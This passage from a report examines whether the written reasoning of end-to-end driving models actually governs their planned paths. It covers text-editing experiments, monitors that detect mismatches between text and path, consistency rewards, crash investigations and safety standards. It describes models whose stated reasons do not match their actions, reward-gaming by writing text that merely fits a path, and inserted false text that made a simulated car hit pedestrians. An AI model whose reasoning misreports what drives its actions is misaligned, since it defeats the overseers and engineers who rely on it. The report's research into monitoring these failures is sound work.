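The same team also edited the images to remove whichever object the model had given as its reason. The new text consistently left out that object, which suggests that the reasons aren't simply made up. But the planned path didn't always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but it planned almost the same path. Manalu and colleagues give no figure for how often this happened.

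### Stated direction and the curve of the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked the unedited text. Whenever a model wrote that it would move left or right, they looked at which side its planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Stated side matched the path | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
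| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For Alpamayo 1.5 this is no better than tossing a coin, which is odd for the model that responded best to changes of meaning.

The shape of the road may be part of the explanation. The endpoint test measures how far the path ends to the side of a straight line along the car's initial heading, and it doesn't correct for bends. An Alpamayo plan lasts 6.4 seconds, so a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, staying in its lane takes the car 64² / (2 × 500) = 4.1 metres to the side. If the road bends right and the car nudges 1 metre left around a parked van, the path still ends about 3 metres to the right, and the test counts a contradiction. A car that passes the van and pulls back in before the plan ends may also finish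 on either side of the line.

The distortion would be much smaller for real turns at junctions, which move the endpoint by many metres. AutoVLA's gap of 7 metres suggests that its statements were often about turns, whereas the Alpamayo examples are mostly about nudges. The difference between the models may therefore largely reflect what each writes about. But left and right bends should partly cancel out in the medians, and a gap of 1 centimetre is still surprisingly small. Finding out how often Alpamayo 1.5's statements contradict its actions would require repeating the test with positions measured from the lane.

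AutoVLA's high score doesn't prove faithfulness either. The model receives a driving instruction as well as images, and an instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left. The edits showed that the sentence itself had little influence on the path.

### How often do text and path disagree?

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, had people compare a driving model's text with its path, with the road layout in view. The 150 pairs came from Alpamayo 1.5 driving in simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. Before looking at each path, they judged whether the text was reliable, meaning that its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre was safe and the reason supported the decision.

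A third of the texts (50) failed. Of these, 43 made a claim that the scene didn't support, such as that a vehicle was "directly ahead" when it was in the next lane. Seven proposed something unsafe, six did not make sense, and some failed in two ways. The texts were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping in lane, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and three of eight cases of giving way, which are the situations where an engineer would most want an explanation.

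Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't match what the text said. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). Nine unsafe paths is a small number, but if mismatches were unrelated to danger, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand samples. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so none of these rates applies to ordinary driving. One person did most of the labelling, although a second agreed on nine of ten reliability labels and all ten comparisons of text and path.

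These results make a mismatch useful as a warning, provided that software can detect it. Yu and colleagues built three monitors for this. The first looks up phrases in the text and applies fixed rules to the path. The second gives a language model the text and the planned positions, and asks for a score from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear match). The third adds the path's distance from the centre of the lane, taken from a detailed map. They summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect monitor:

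$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of mismatches found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of mismatches missed. The last two rows below use Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model.

| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases and rules | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Language model with positions only | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Language model with lane geometry | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |

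Lane geometry improved the result for all four models tried as judges, from between 0.56 and 0.62 to between 0.65 and 0.82. The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms, many of them on curved roads. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a bin in its lane, and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. A judge given only the positions flagged a contradiction. But the lane bent right, and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, a nudge of 1.5 metres in the stated direction. Manalu and colleagues' endpoint test would also have counted this path as a contradiction.

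The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe paths it missed matched the text exactly, so no comparison of text and path could have caught them. The monitor also had no data on the distance to other vehicles, which makes a stated plan to keep that distance hard to check.

### Why do some studies find a stronger link?

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) also replaced the models' text in *VLADriveBench*, using the CARLA simulator, and they describe the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 as "strongly causal". On an empty road, inserting a sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 metres. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres.

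Those changes are small, but they add up in a closed loop because each new plan starts from the slightly lower speed that the last one produced. After 5.9 seconds with the imaginary car in the model's text, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have.

The next experiment shows why a strong link can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The car still stopped every time for another car blocking the lane. The false text overrode the camera input only when the obstacle was hard to see.

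In ORION, by contrast, the text affected the planned path regardless of what it meant. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout another drive, where it shortened the plan at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, the text still shortened the plan at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

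Without these tests, ORION would have looked like the more faithful model. Its text agreed with its change of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and distance, while Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% when approaching a stopped car. This was partly because Alpamayo 1.5 slowed down early and kept writing that it should slow down when it was already crawling.

The two teams that edited text largely agree that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the text's meaning, Alpamayo-R1 does so less, and ORION hardly does. They differ over how strong the effect is, mainly because they compare it with different things. Manalu and colleagues divide it by the effect of losing all the cameras. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with the random variation between runs, and let it build up over several seconds. They also used an empty road, so the cameras showed no obstacle that competed with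 the text. Neither Alpamayo model had been trained on CARLA's artificial images. A model that interprets the images poorly probably relies more on its own text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits. They tested only changes of speed, so a nudge to the wrong side would not have counted.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work at NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes. They degraded the images with noise, fog or a change of brightness, but did not edit the model's written reasons. This changed the reasons in about a third of 15,968 trials. In those trials, the path differed from the original by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reasons stayed the same.

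Priyadershi and Frtunikj calculate these distances by squaring the gaps at all 64 points of the path, adding the squares and taking the square root, so a constant gap of 1 metre gives a distance of 8. The distances are therefore not displacement errors. The two averages would correspond to constant gaps of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres, which is still a large difference.

But it doesn't show that the text influenced the path. If fog hides a lorry, the lorry may disappear from both the sentence and the plan, even if the planner never uses the sentence. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept this and call the link correlational. Two outputs can change together without one causing the other, so their 5.3-fold difference is compatible with the weak effects that Manalu and colleagues measured in the same model.

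They also switched the text off by limiting it to a single token. The average displacement error from the human path rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, so writing something helps. It is less clear whether the text's meaning helps, since a model trained always to write a sentence may plan badly without one. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, filler moved Alpamayo-R1's path only 3 centimetres further than a paraphrase did, compared with 22 centimetres for deleting the text.

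A correlation can still be useful for monitoring. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated any change in the text as an alarm. With mild noise, the alarm caught 79% of the large deviations and gave false alarms in 4% of the other cases. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63% and gave false alarms in 27%. But the method needs a clean copy of each image for comparison, which a car driving through fog doesn't have.

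### Rewarding agreement between text and path

The most direct remedy is to reward a model during training when its text and path agree. *Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning with such a reward and reports a 37% improvement in consistency. The downloadable Alpamayo-R1 did not go through this stage, according to Manalu and colleagues, but Alpamayo 1.5 did. That may be why negating the decision moves Alpamayo 1.5's path 18% as much as blanking the camera does, compared with 3% for Alpamayo-R1. But the two models differ in other ways too. Alpamayo 1.5 has a new language model, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), and was trained on more data, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

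A model rewarded for agreement between its text and its actions can get the reward by writing sentences that fit a path it would have planned anyway. The text then describes the action accurately but not the reason for it. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's text before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes and found that the path often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse.

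They therefore check the whole chain. Their own model writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision, and finally plans a path. A second network, called Pinocchio, estimates whether each of five pairs is consistent:

1. the images and the description
2. the description and the justification
3. the justification and the decision
4. the decision and the path
5. the justification and the path

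The model's reward rises with these five estimates and with the accuracy of the path. If the text mentions a cyclist who isn't there, the first estimate should be low even when the car's braking matches the text exactly.

Foutter and colleagues trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training after imitation | Displacement error | Consistent throughout |
|---|---|---|
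| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Rewards for an accurate path and for consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent text, though its path was about 4% less accurate than the best. However, Google's Gemini judged consistency in this test and had also supplied the labels for training Pinocchio, so Pinocchio may partly have learned to write text that Gemini rates as consistent. Gemini's judgments matched the majority of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases.

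In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 images. They report that their model responded properly in both text and path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5. The rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes against three. The difference is too small to show that models with faithful reasoning handle rare events better, and both models failed in more than 90% of scenes.

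They also point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. To rule that out, someone would have to edit the text the trained model writes and see whether the path changes to match, as Manalu and colleagues did with the other models.

### Binding the path to a stated decision

Designers can also change how the decision reaches the planner. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, started from MindDrive, a model that uses its written decision only to choose among seven candidate paths. These paths were nearly identical, so the choice made little difference. In one simulated drive, MindDrive repeatedly output decisions to hold a slow or moderate speed while its plans had the car accelerating, and the car hit a pedestrian.

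In Commit2Drive, the language model commits to one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as the speed to reach. A table converts this commitment into a code for the planner. The code contains nothing else from the language model, so the planner can't pick up hidden hints from the text, as ORION's planner could from its planning token.

The planner could still ignore the code and predict the path from the scene alone. This would be easy with ordinary recordings, which pair each scene with only one decision and one path. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the same scene several decisions, each with its own correct path. If the expert driver in a simulator recording slowed down, the researchers changed the timing of the recorded path to show the car stopping or keeping its speed. They left out any version that led to a collision or broke a traffic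 rule. During training, the planner has to produce a different path for each decision, and only the code indicates which decision to follow.

To measure how well the planner obeys, Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of moments at which the decision *dₜ* differs from the decision Φ(*aₜ*) that a fixed rule reads from the planned path *aₜ*:

$$\text{mismatch}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(a_t)\neq d_t\big]$$

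The rule classes a plan as "slow down", for example, if the speed drops by more than 1 metre per second but the car doesn't stop. In closed-loop driving, the mismatch was 83.5% for MindDrive and 1.8% for Commit2Drive. MindDrive's figure is high partly because the rule has to separate keeping speed from accelerating. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at decisions to stop or slow down, the mismatch was 19.8% for MindDrive and 0.8% for Commit2Drive.

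Zhang and colleagues also ran a stronger test of faithfulness by forcing the decision to a different value. Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The extra answers for each scene mattered most. Without them, the mismatch in a version trained only by imitation rose from 2% to 25%.

Driving performance did not get worse. Commit2Drive scored 78.5 out of 100 on the simulator's test routes. MindDrive scored 73.2 on the same computer and 78.0 in its own publication.

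The car's actual motion differed from its stated decision 52.4% of the time, because the car replans constantly and the next plan may contain a different decision. An engineer who finds "slow down" in the log three seconds before a crash can't assume that the car slowed down, so she also has to read the decisions that followed.

The design also covers only speed, so the text could still be wrong about which side of a van the car will pass. For speed decisions, though, the design makes faults easier to locate. If the log contains "keep speed" just before the car hits a pedestrian, the engineer knows that the decision was wrong and the planner carried it out. If the log contains "stop" but the plan kept the car moving, the planner was at fault. The engineer can also replace the decision with a written rule, such as stopping at red lights, without retraining the planner. When Zhang and colleagues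 did this with two rules, the driving score on ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

It is harder to establish why the model decided to keep its speed. Commit2Drive uses short statements from its own perception, such as the presence of a red light, to exclude unsafe choices. If perception misses the pedestrian, "keep speed" remains an option, and a planner that follows its instructions 99% of the time will drive on. *Counterfactual VLA* describes a model that reviews and revises its intended actions before the car moves. This could catch some bad decisions, but the review relies on the same cameras.

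## Does a less opaque model make faults easier to find?

If a car's log contains "stop" but its plan kept the car moving, an engineer knows where to start looking for the fault. Most of the methods described so far rely on the hope that records like this make faults easier to find, but few people have tested it. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) repeat the common view that engineers can easily identify where an error began in a modular system, but they also point out that automotive researchers have not thoroughly explored how explanations affect safety.

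The evidence comes from crash investigations, where people had to find a real cause, and from experiments, where participants had to understand a model that researchers had chosen.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, and she was not at a crossing. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene in emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The software worked in stages and logged the output of each one. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the log to reconstruct how it had classed the woman and where it had expected her to go:

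| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
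| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The predictions follow from two rules. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate a speed, so it often treated the woman as stationary. When the class stayed the same, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. The software could not correctly predict her path across the road under either rule. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people who cross the road outside a marked crossing.

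The logged speeds allow a rough calculation of how much this mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that point would still have saved her. When the software first predicted a collision, at 1.2 seconds, the car was only about 22 metres away.

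Even then, the car did not brake hard. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. If it could no longer prevent the crash after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car only gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

An engineer can also calculate what a change would have done. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within the old limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Both figures ignore any delay in the brakes. The ISO definition of analysability includes assessing the effect of a change, which takes only arithmetic here.

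Uber also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a software version from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result comes from Uber's own test, and it doesn't show how much each repair contributed because the new version also contained other changes.

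The log showed that the class kept changing, but not what in the laser data made it change. Keeping the earlier positions made it less urgent to find the reason, but did not reveal it. The crash also had causes outside the driving software. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, and that Uber's safety culture was inadequate.

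### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was thrown in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked too late, ran over her and stopped. Almost at once, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned a technical investigation, which is public in redacted form. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines its timeline with material from a companion report by lawyers:

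| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian could collide |
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side collision |
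| 1.8 | The car stops and moves off again |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The investigators could follow the dragging from one step to the next:

1. The software's estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong, partly because the car's own body blocked the view of its laser sensors.
2. The collision detector therefore registered a side collision, although the car had run her over.
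3. After a side collision, the software's rule was to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in that lane, but a labelling error in the map meant that the software didn't accept its position as a stopping place.

Investigators could also rule out a plausible cause of the dragging. The software had not classified the pedestrian consistently before the impact, and a similar inconsistency had mattered in the Tempe crash. But here the software's rule for responding to a collision treated everything except vehicles in the same way as a pedestrian, so the inconsistency did not contribute to the dragging. Investigators could tell whether it mattered in each crash because they could read the rules that used the classification.

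Cruise then recalled its software. The recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers 950 units and lists the collision detection subsystem as the faulty part.

The record was less helpful for understanding the learned parts and for judging what the car should have done. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned predictor forecast that she would be out of the way in time. The log contains that forecast but not the reasons for it. The investigators thought a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman emphasises that the car could have avoided her entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, and that it never accounted for a possible collision between two road users whose paths it was already predicting. They disagree about which standard to apply, and more data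 would not settle that.

The role of the people involved was harder to reconstruct than that of the software. According to Fortune (2024), the inquiry established nearly every detail of the crash, but not exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening.

### Investigations of Tesla's software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver must supervise, has used an end-to-end model since version 12 in 2024. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

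The agency could establish much of what went wrong. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras' view had degraded or did not warn the driver until just before impact. The agency learned of more such crashes from Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

It was much harder to find out why, or whether Tesla had fixed the problem. Tesla had developed an update to the component that detects impaired cameras. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents". In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes, so the agency believes some may be missing from the count.

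NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, shows how an investigation changes when the suspect component is trained. The agency asks how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, how often the component was right and wrong, and what threshold triggers a warning. It also asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers a warning. As in the approach of Nolte and colleagues, tracing the fault leads to a dataset. For each crash, the agency asks for annotated video and a picture of the path that FSD was planning.

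A separate investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane with FSD engaged. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include how FSD classified the traffic signals and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, and what FSD planned to do.

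That is roughly the table that investigators compiled for Tempe, but it may be less useful here. In Uber's software, an object's predicted path depended on its class by a known rule, whereas a readable output in an end-to-end model may come from a side branch that the planner doesn't use, as in PARA-Drive. If FSD correctly classified a light as red and drove through it anyway, the timeline would rule out misclassification but leave the actual cause unknown.

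These investigations have not produced a public explanation comparable to the ones for Tempe and San Francisco. In July 2026, NHTSA was still collecting evidence on the visibility crashes, a stage that could lead to a recall, according to Transport Topics. In October, the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson reported further deaths and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

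### Is the end-to-end design to blame?

These cases can't show whether end-to-end models make crashes harder to explain, because they differ in too many other ways. An Uber executive sat in the NTSB group that examined the software, whereas Tesla answers written questions. Uber and Cruise each had to explain one crash by a car from their own fleet, while Tesla has to find relevant crashes among millions of customers' cars. Some of the delay is also administrative. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to supply its FSD usage figures, after the company cited the holidays and its other work for the agency.

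The Tesla crashes also don't all involve end-to-end driving. The fatal crash in reduced visibility happened in November 2023, before version 12, and that investigation mostly concerns the component that detects impaired cameras. Secrecy and missing data could explain most of the difference between these investigations and the earlier ones.

The two solved cases support the narrower claim that readable stages help people find faults in the rules that connect them. One such rule made Uber's software discard a pedestrian's earlier positions, and another made Cruise's software pull over. But the modular design also made these faults possible. An end-to-end model need not have a hand-written rule that discards a pedestrian's earlier positions. It may still lose track of her, and then nobody can point to the line of code responsible.

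Uber's most convincing evidence didn't depend on readable stages. Any company that keeps its sensor recordings can run them through a new version of an end-to-end model and see whether it brakes. This is a good test of a repair, but engineers still need some idea of where the fault is before they can make one.

### What experiments with people have found

In an experiment, researchers can give similar people the same model and vary only what they see of it. The test by Zemni and colleagues is the closest to fault-finding in driving. Of the 20 people who saw counterfactual images, 13 noticed a classifier's flaw, and none of the 20 without them did. If the images had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 50,000 experiments.

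In a 2023 paper by Paleja and colleagues, end users rated decision trees that drive as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. Simulating a policy means working out by hand what it will do. This shows whether a person can follow the policy, but a person can follow a faulty rule correctly without noticing the fault.

Outside driving, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 participants estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model weighted each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its inputs and its answer. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently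 because they had too much information to take in.

This result counts against using opaqueness as a stand-in for ease of analysis, because making the model less opaque made its errors harder to notice. It may not apply to engineers, who have more time and training than people recruited for an online study. The participants also had to spot a bad answer about one apartment, whereas an engineer usually knows that the car has crashed and is looking for the reason.

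In another experiment, people judged whether a model was fit for use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and showed people the classifiers' answers along with heatmaps. The participants failed to identify the faulty models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on whether the answers were right, which they could have judged without any explanation.

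### Confidence without accuracy

Professionals can also trust these tools too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The data scientists used two common tools, one that builds readable models and one that explains opaque ones. They tended to overtrust and misuse both, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. An engineer who overtrusts a chart in this way may stop looking for faults too early, and would then be worse off than with no chart.

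Atakishiyev and colleagues note that researchers have mainly used explanations in driving to increase public trust and make systems more transparent. There is a commercial reason for this, since a survey cited by Kuznietsov and colleagues found that 68% of US drivers are wary of self-driving cars. But a passenger's comfort doesn't indicate how quickly an engineer can find a fault.

Kuznietsov and colleagues argue that explanations should match people's trust to what the car can do. To test whether explanations do this, researchers would have to include cars that drive badly and check whether trust falls. The Tesla crashes show why matching trust to ability matters. NHTSA suspects the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, and it has asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

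### How to test the stand-in directly

None of these experiments measured how long engineers take to find a fault in a complete driving model. A fair test would start with models whose faults the researchers know. They might train one planner on recordings in which every parked van has the wrong label, and make another discard a pedestrian's earlier positions, as Uber's software did. They could make the test more realistic by also putting back faults that a company has already found and repaired.

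The researchers would then assign engineers to tools at random. Every engineer would get the same crash recordings, the ordinary logs and permission to run the model. One group would get nothing else, and the other groups would also get heatmaps, stage outputs or written reasons. Without random assignment, the most experienced engineers might choose the most advanced tools, which would make those tools look more effective than they are.

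The main outcome would be the time to a correct diagnosis. Before the test, the researchers would have to write down what counts as correct, because "perception failed" is too vague to guide a repair. They would also have to count the engineers who never find the fault. One way is to set a time limit *L* and calculate

$$\text{average time}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(t_i,L)$$

where *tᵢ* is engineer *i*'s time to a correct diagnosis and *n* is the number of engineers in the group. Anyone who gives a wrong answer or none counts as having taken the full time.

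Suppose engineers have 120 minutes to find a fault. Two of the five engineers with heatmaps find it, after 20 and 30 minutes, and the other three fail. All five engineers with ordinary logs find it, after 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 minutes. Among the engineers who succeed, the heatmap group appears more than twice as fast, averaging 25 minutes against 60 for the log group. If each failure is counted as 120 minutes, the heatmap group averages 82 minutes and the log group still averages 60.

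Some engineers should receive a misleading explanation, such as a heatmap from another scene, to show how much a bad tool misleads people. Others should receive a model with no planted fault, because a tool that leads people to report faults everywhere is useless. Asking the engineers how sure they are of each diagnosis would show whether a tool raises confidence more than accuracy.

Such a test is expensive but possible. If 40% of engineers find a fault within the limit using ordinary logs and a new tool raises this to 70%, researchers need about 42 engineers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer if each engineer worked on several faults, some with ordinary logs and others with the new tool.

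This would show which tools help. To test whether opaqueness is a good stand-in for ease of analysis, the researchers would also have to score each model's opaqueness separately, for instance by how badly engineers predict its behaviour in new scenes, and then check whether faults take longer to find in the more opaque models. They would have to check this for each kind of fault, because a model in which a bad rule is easy to find may not help engineers find a mislabelled van.

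## What do standards and regulators require?

Carmakers can sell cars with opaque driving models. The main rules on automated driving require a manufacturer to show that its car is safe, record how it drives and report serious incidents. An interpretable model may make it easier to show that the car is safe, but manufacturers can choose which kind of model to use.

### The standard for AI in cars

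The most detailed guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a processor that returns a wrong result. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, where the system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. For example, a network may miss people in wheelchairs because its training data contained too few of them.

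According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to be possible. The document therefore centres on an *assurance argument*, which a company writes for each project to link its claims about the AI's safety to evidence. The numbered clauses contain the requirements, and the annexes are "informative", meaning they only give advice.

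| Part | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 8 | Assurance arguments | Requirements |
| Clause 11 | Data | Requirements |
| Clause 13 | Safety analysis | Requirements |
| Annex C | Gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning | Advice |
| Annex D | Safety-related properties of AI systems | Advice |
| Annex G | Design and development measures | Advice |

Explanation methods have a small place in this scheme. An August 2024 ISO draft listed "attention or saliency maps" and "interpretable latent features" in Annex G, next to measures such as adding varied training data. The annex is informative, so it can't require companies to use either method. The two entries together took up less than a page, while the clause on data is about 16 pages long in the published version.

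Annex D, which discusses safety-related properties, has no more force. ISO describes these properties as a subset of the AI properties in a more general standard, ISO/IEC 22989. That standard defines explainability, robustness and reliability, but an informative annex can't set a minimum for any of them. Annex C adapts the system and software parts of ISO 26262 to machine learning. The software part contains the methods that Salay and Czarnecki scored, so ISO evidently agrees that engineers can't apply all of them unchanged to a trained network.

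The safety analysis in clause 13 concentrates on insufficiencies and draws on test results as well as analytical techniques. Annex E works through one technique, STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis). For a braking network, it might go like this:

1. The engineers name the loss they want to prevent, such as hitting a pedestrian.
2. They draw the control structure, from the cameras through the network to the brakes.
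3. They list the unsafe actions, which are failing to brake, braking needlessly, braking too late and releasing the brakes too early.
4. For each action, they look for scenarios that could cause it, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van when the training data contain few such scenes.
5. They choose measures, such as more recordings or a lower speed beside parked vans.

Engineers can do this without reading the network's weights. But the fourth step depends on what they can think of, and they are unlikely to think of a shadow that makes the network brake unless something has drawn their attention to it.

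### How to argue for an opaque network

Suppose a company wants to use a network that detects pedestrians but can't explain its individual decisions. Its assurance argument might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the people the car will meet | Counts of recordings by age, clothing, lighting and how much of the body is visible | A group that nobody thought to count |
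| The network misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | Tests on recordings that the developers have never used | Tests that differ from real streets |
| The car copes with unfamiliar conditions | A monitor that compares camera images with the training data and slows the car when they differ | Images that look familiar but still mislead the network |
| The company will find the remaining faults | Reports from cars in use, followed by retraining and new tests | Faults too rare to show up before they kill someone |

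The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles also gives the number of tests for the second claim. For 95% confidence without a single miss, the company needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995\text{ tests}$$

One miss raises the number of tests required to about 4,740. Each test needs a different pedestrian in a different scene, because 30 frames of the same person are closer to one test than to 30. A target of 1 miss in a million would require about 3 million tests, so the company might add a second detector instead.

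If the network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a radar misses 1 in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. But if heavy rain hampers both, the radar might also fail in a fifth of the cases that the network misses. The combined rate is then 1 in 5,000, or 20 times worse. To justify the 1 in 100,000 figure, the company has to show that the two detectors fail for different reasons, which is harder when it doesn't know why the network fails.

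Retraining weakens the argument further. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* points out that even fine-tuning changes a network's weights and makes earlier proofs obsolete. The company can rerun its old tests, but they lose some of their value once developers have used the results to improve the network. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore includes retraining, revalidation and reapproval among its measures for cars already in use.

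Explanations could help with the weak points in the table. If edited images suggest that the network recognises people mainly by their legs, the company can test it on people in long coats. The tests would then provide the evidence, so the explanation could be useful even if it were incomplete or not fully faithful.

### The United Nations rules

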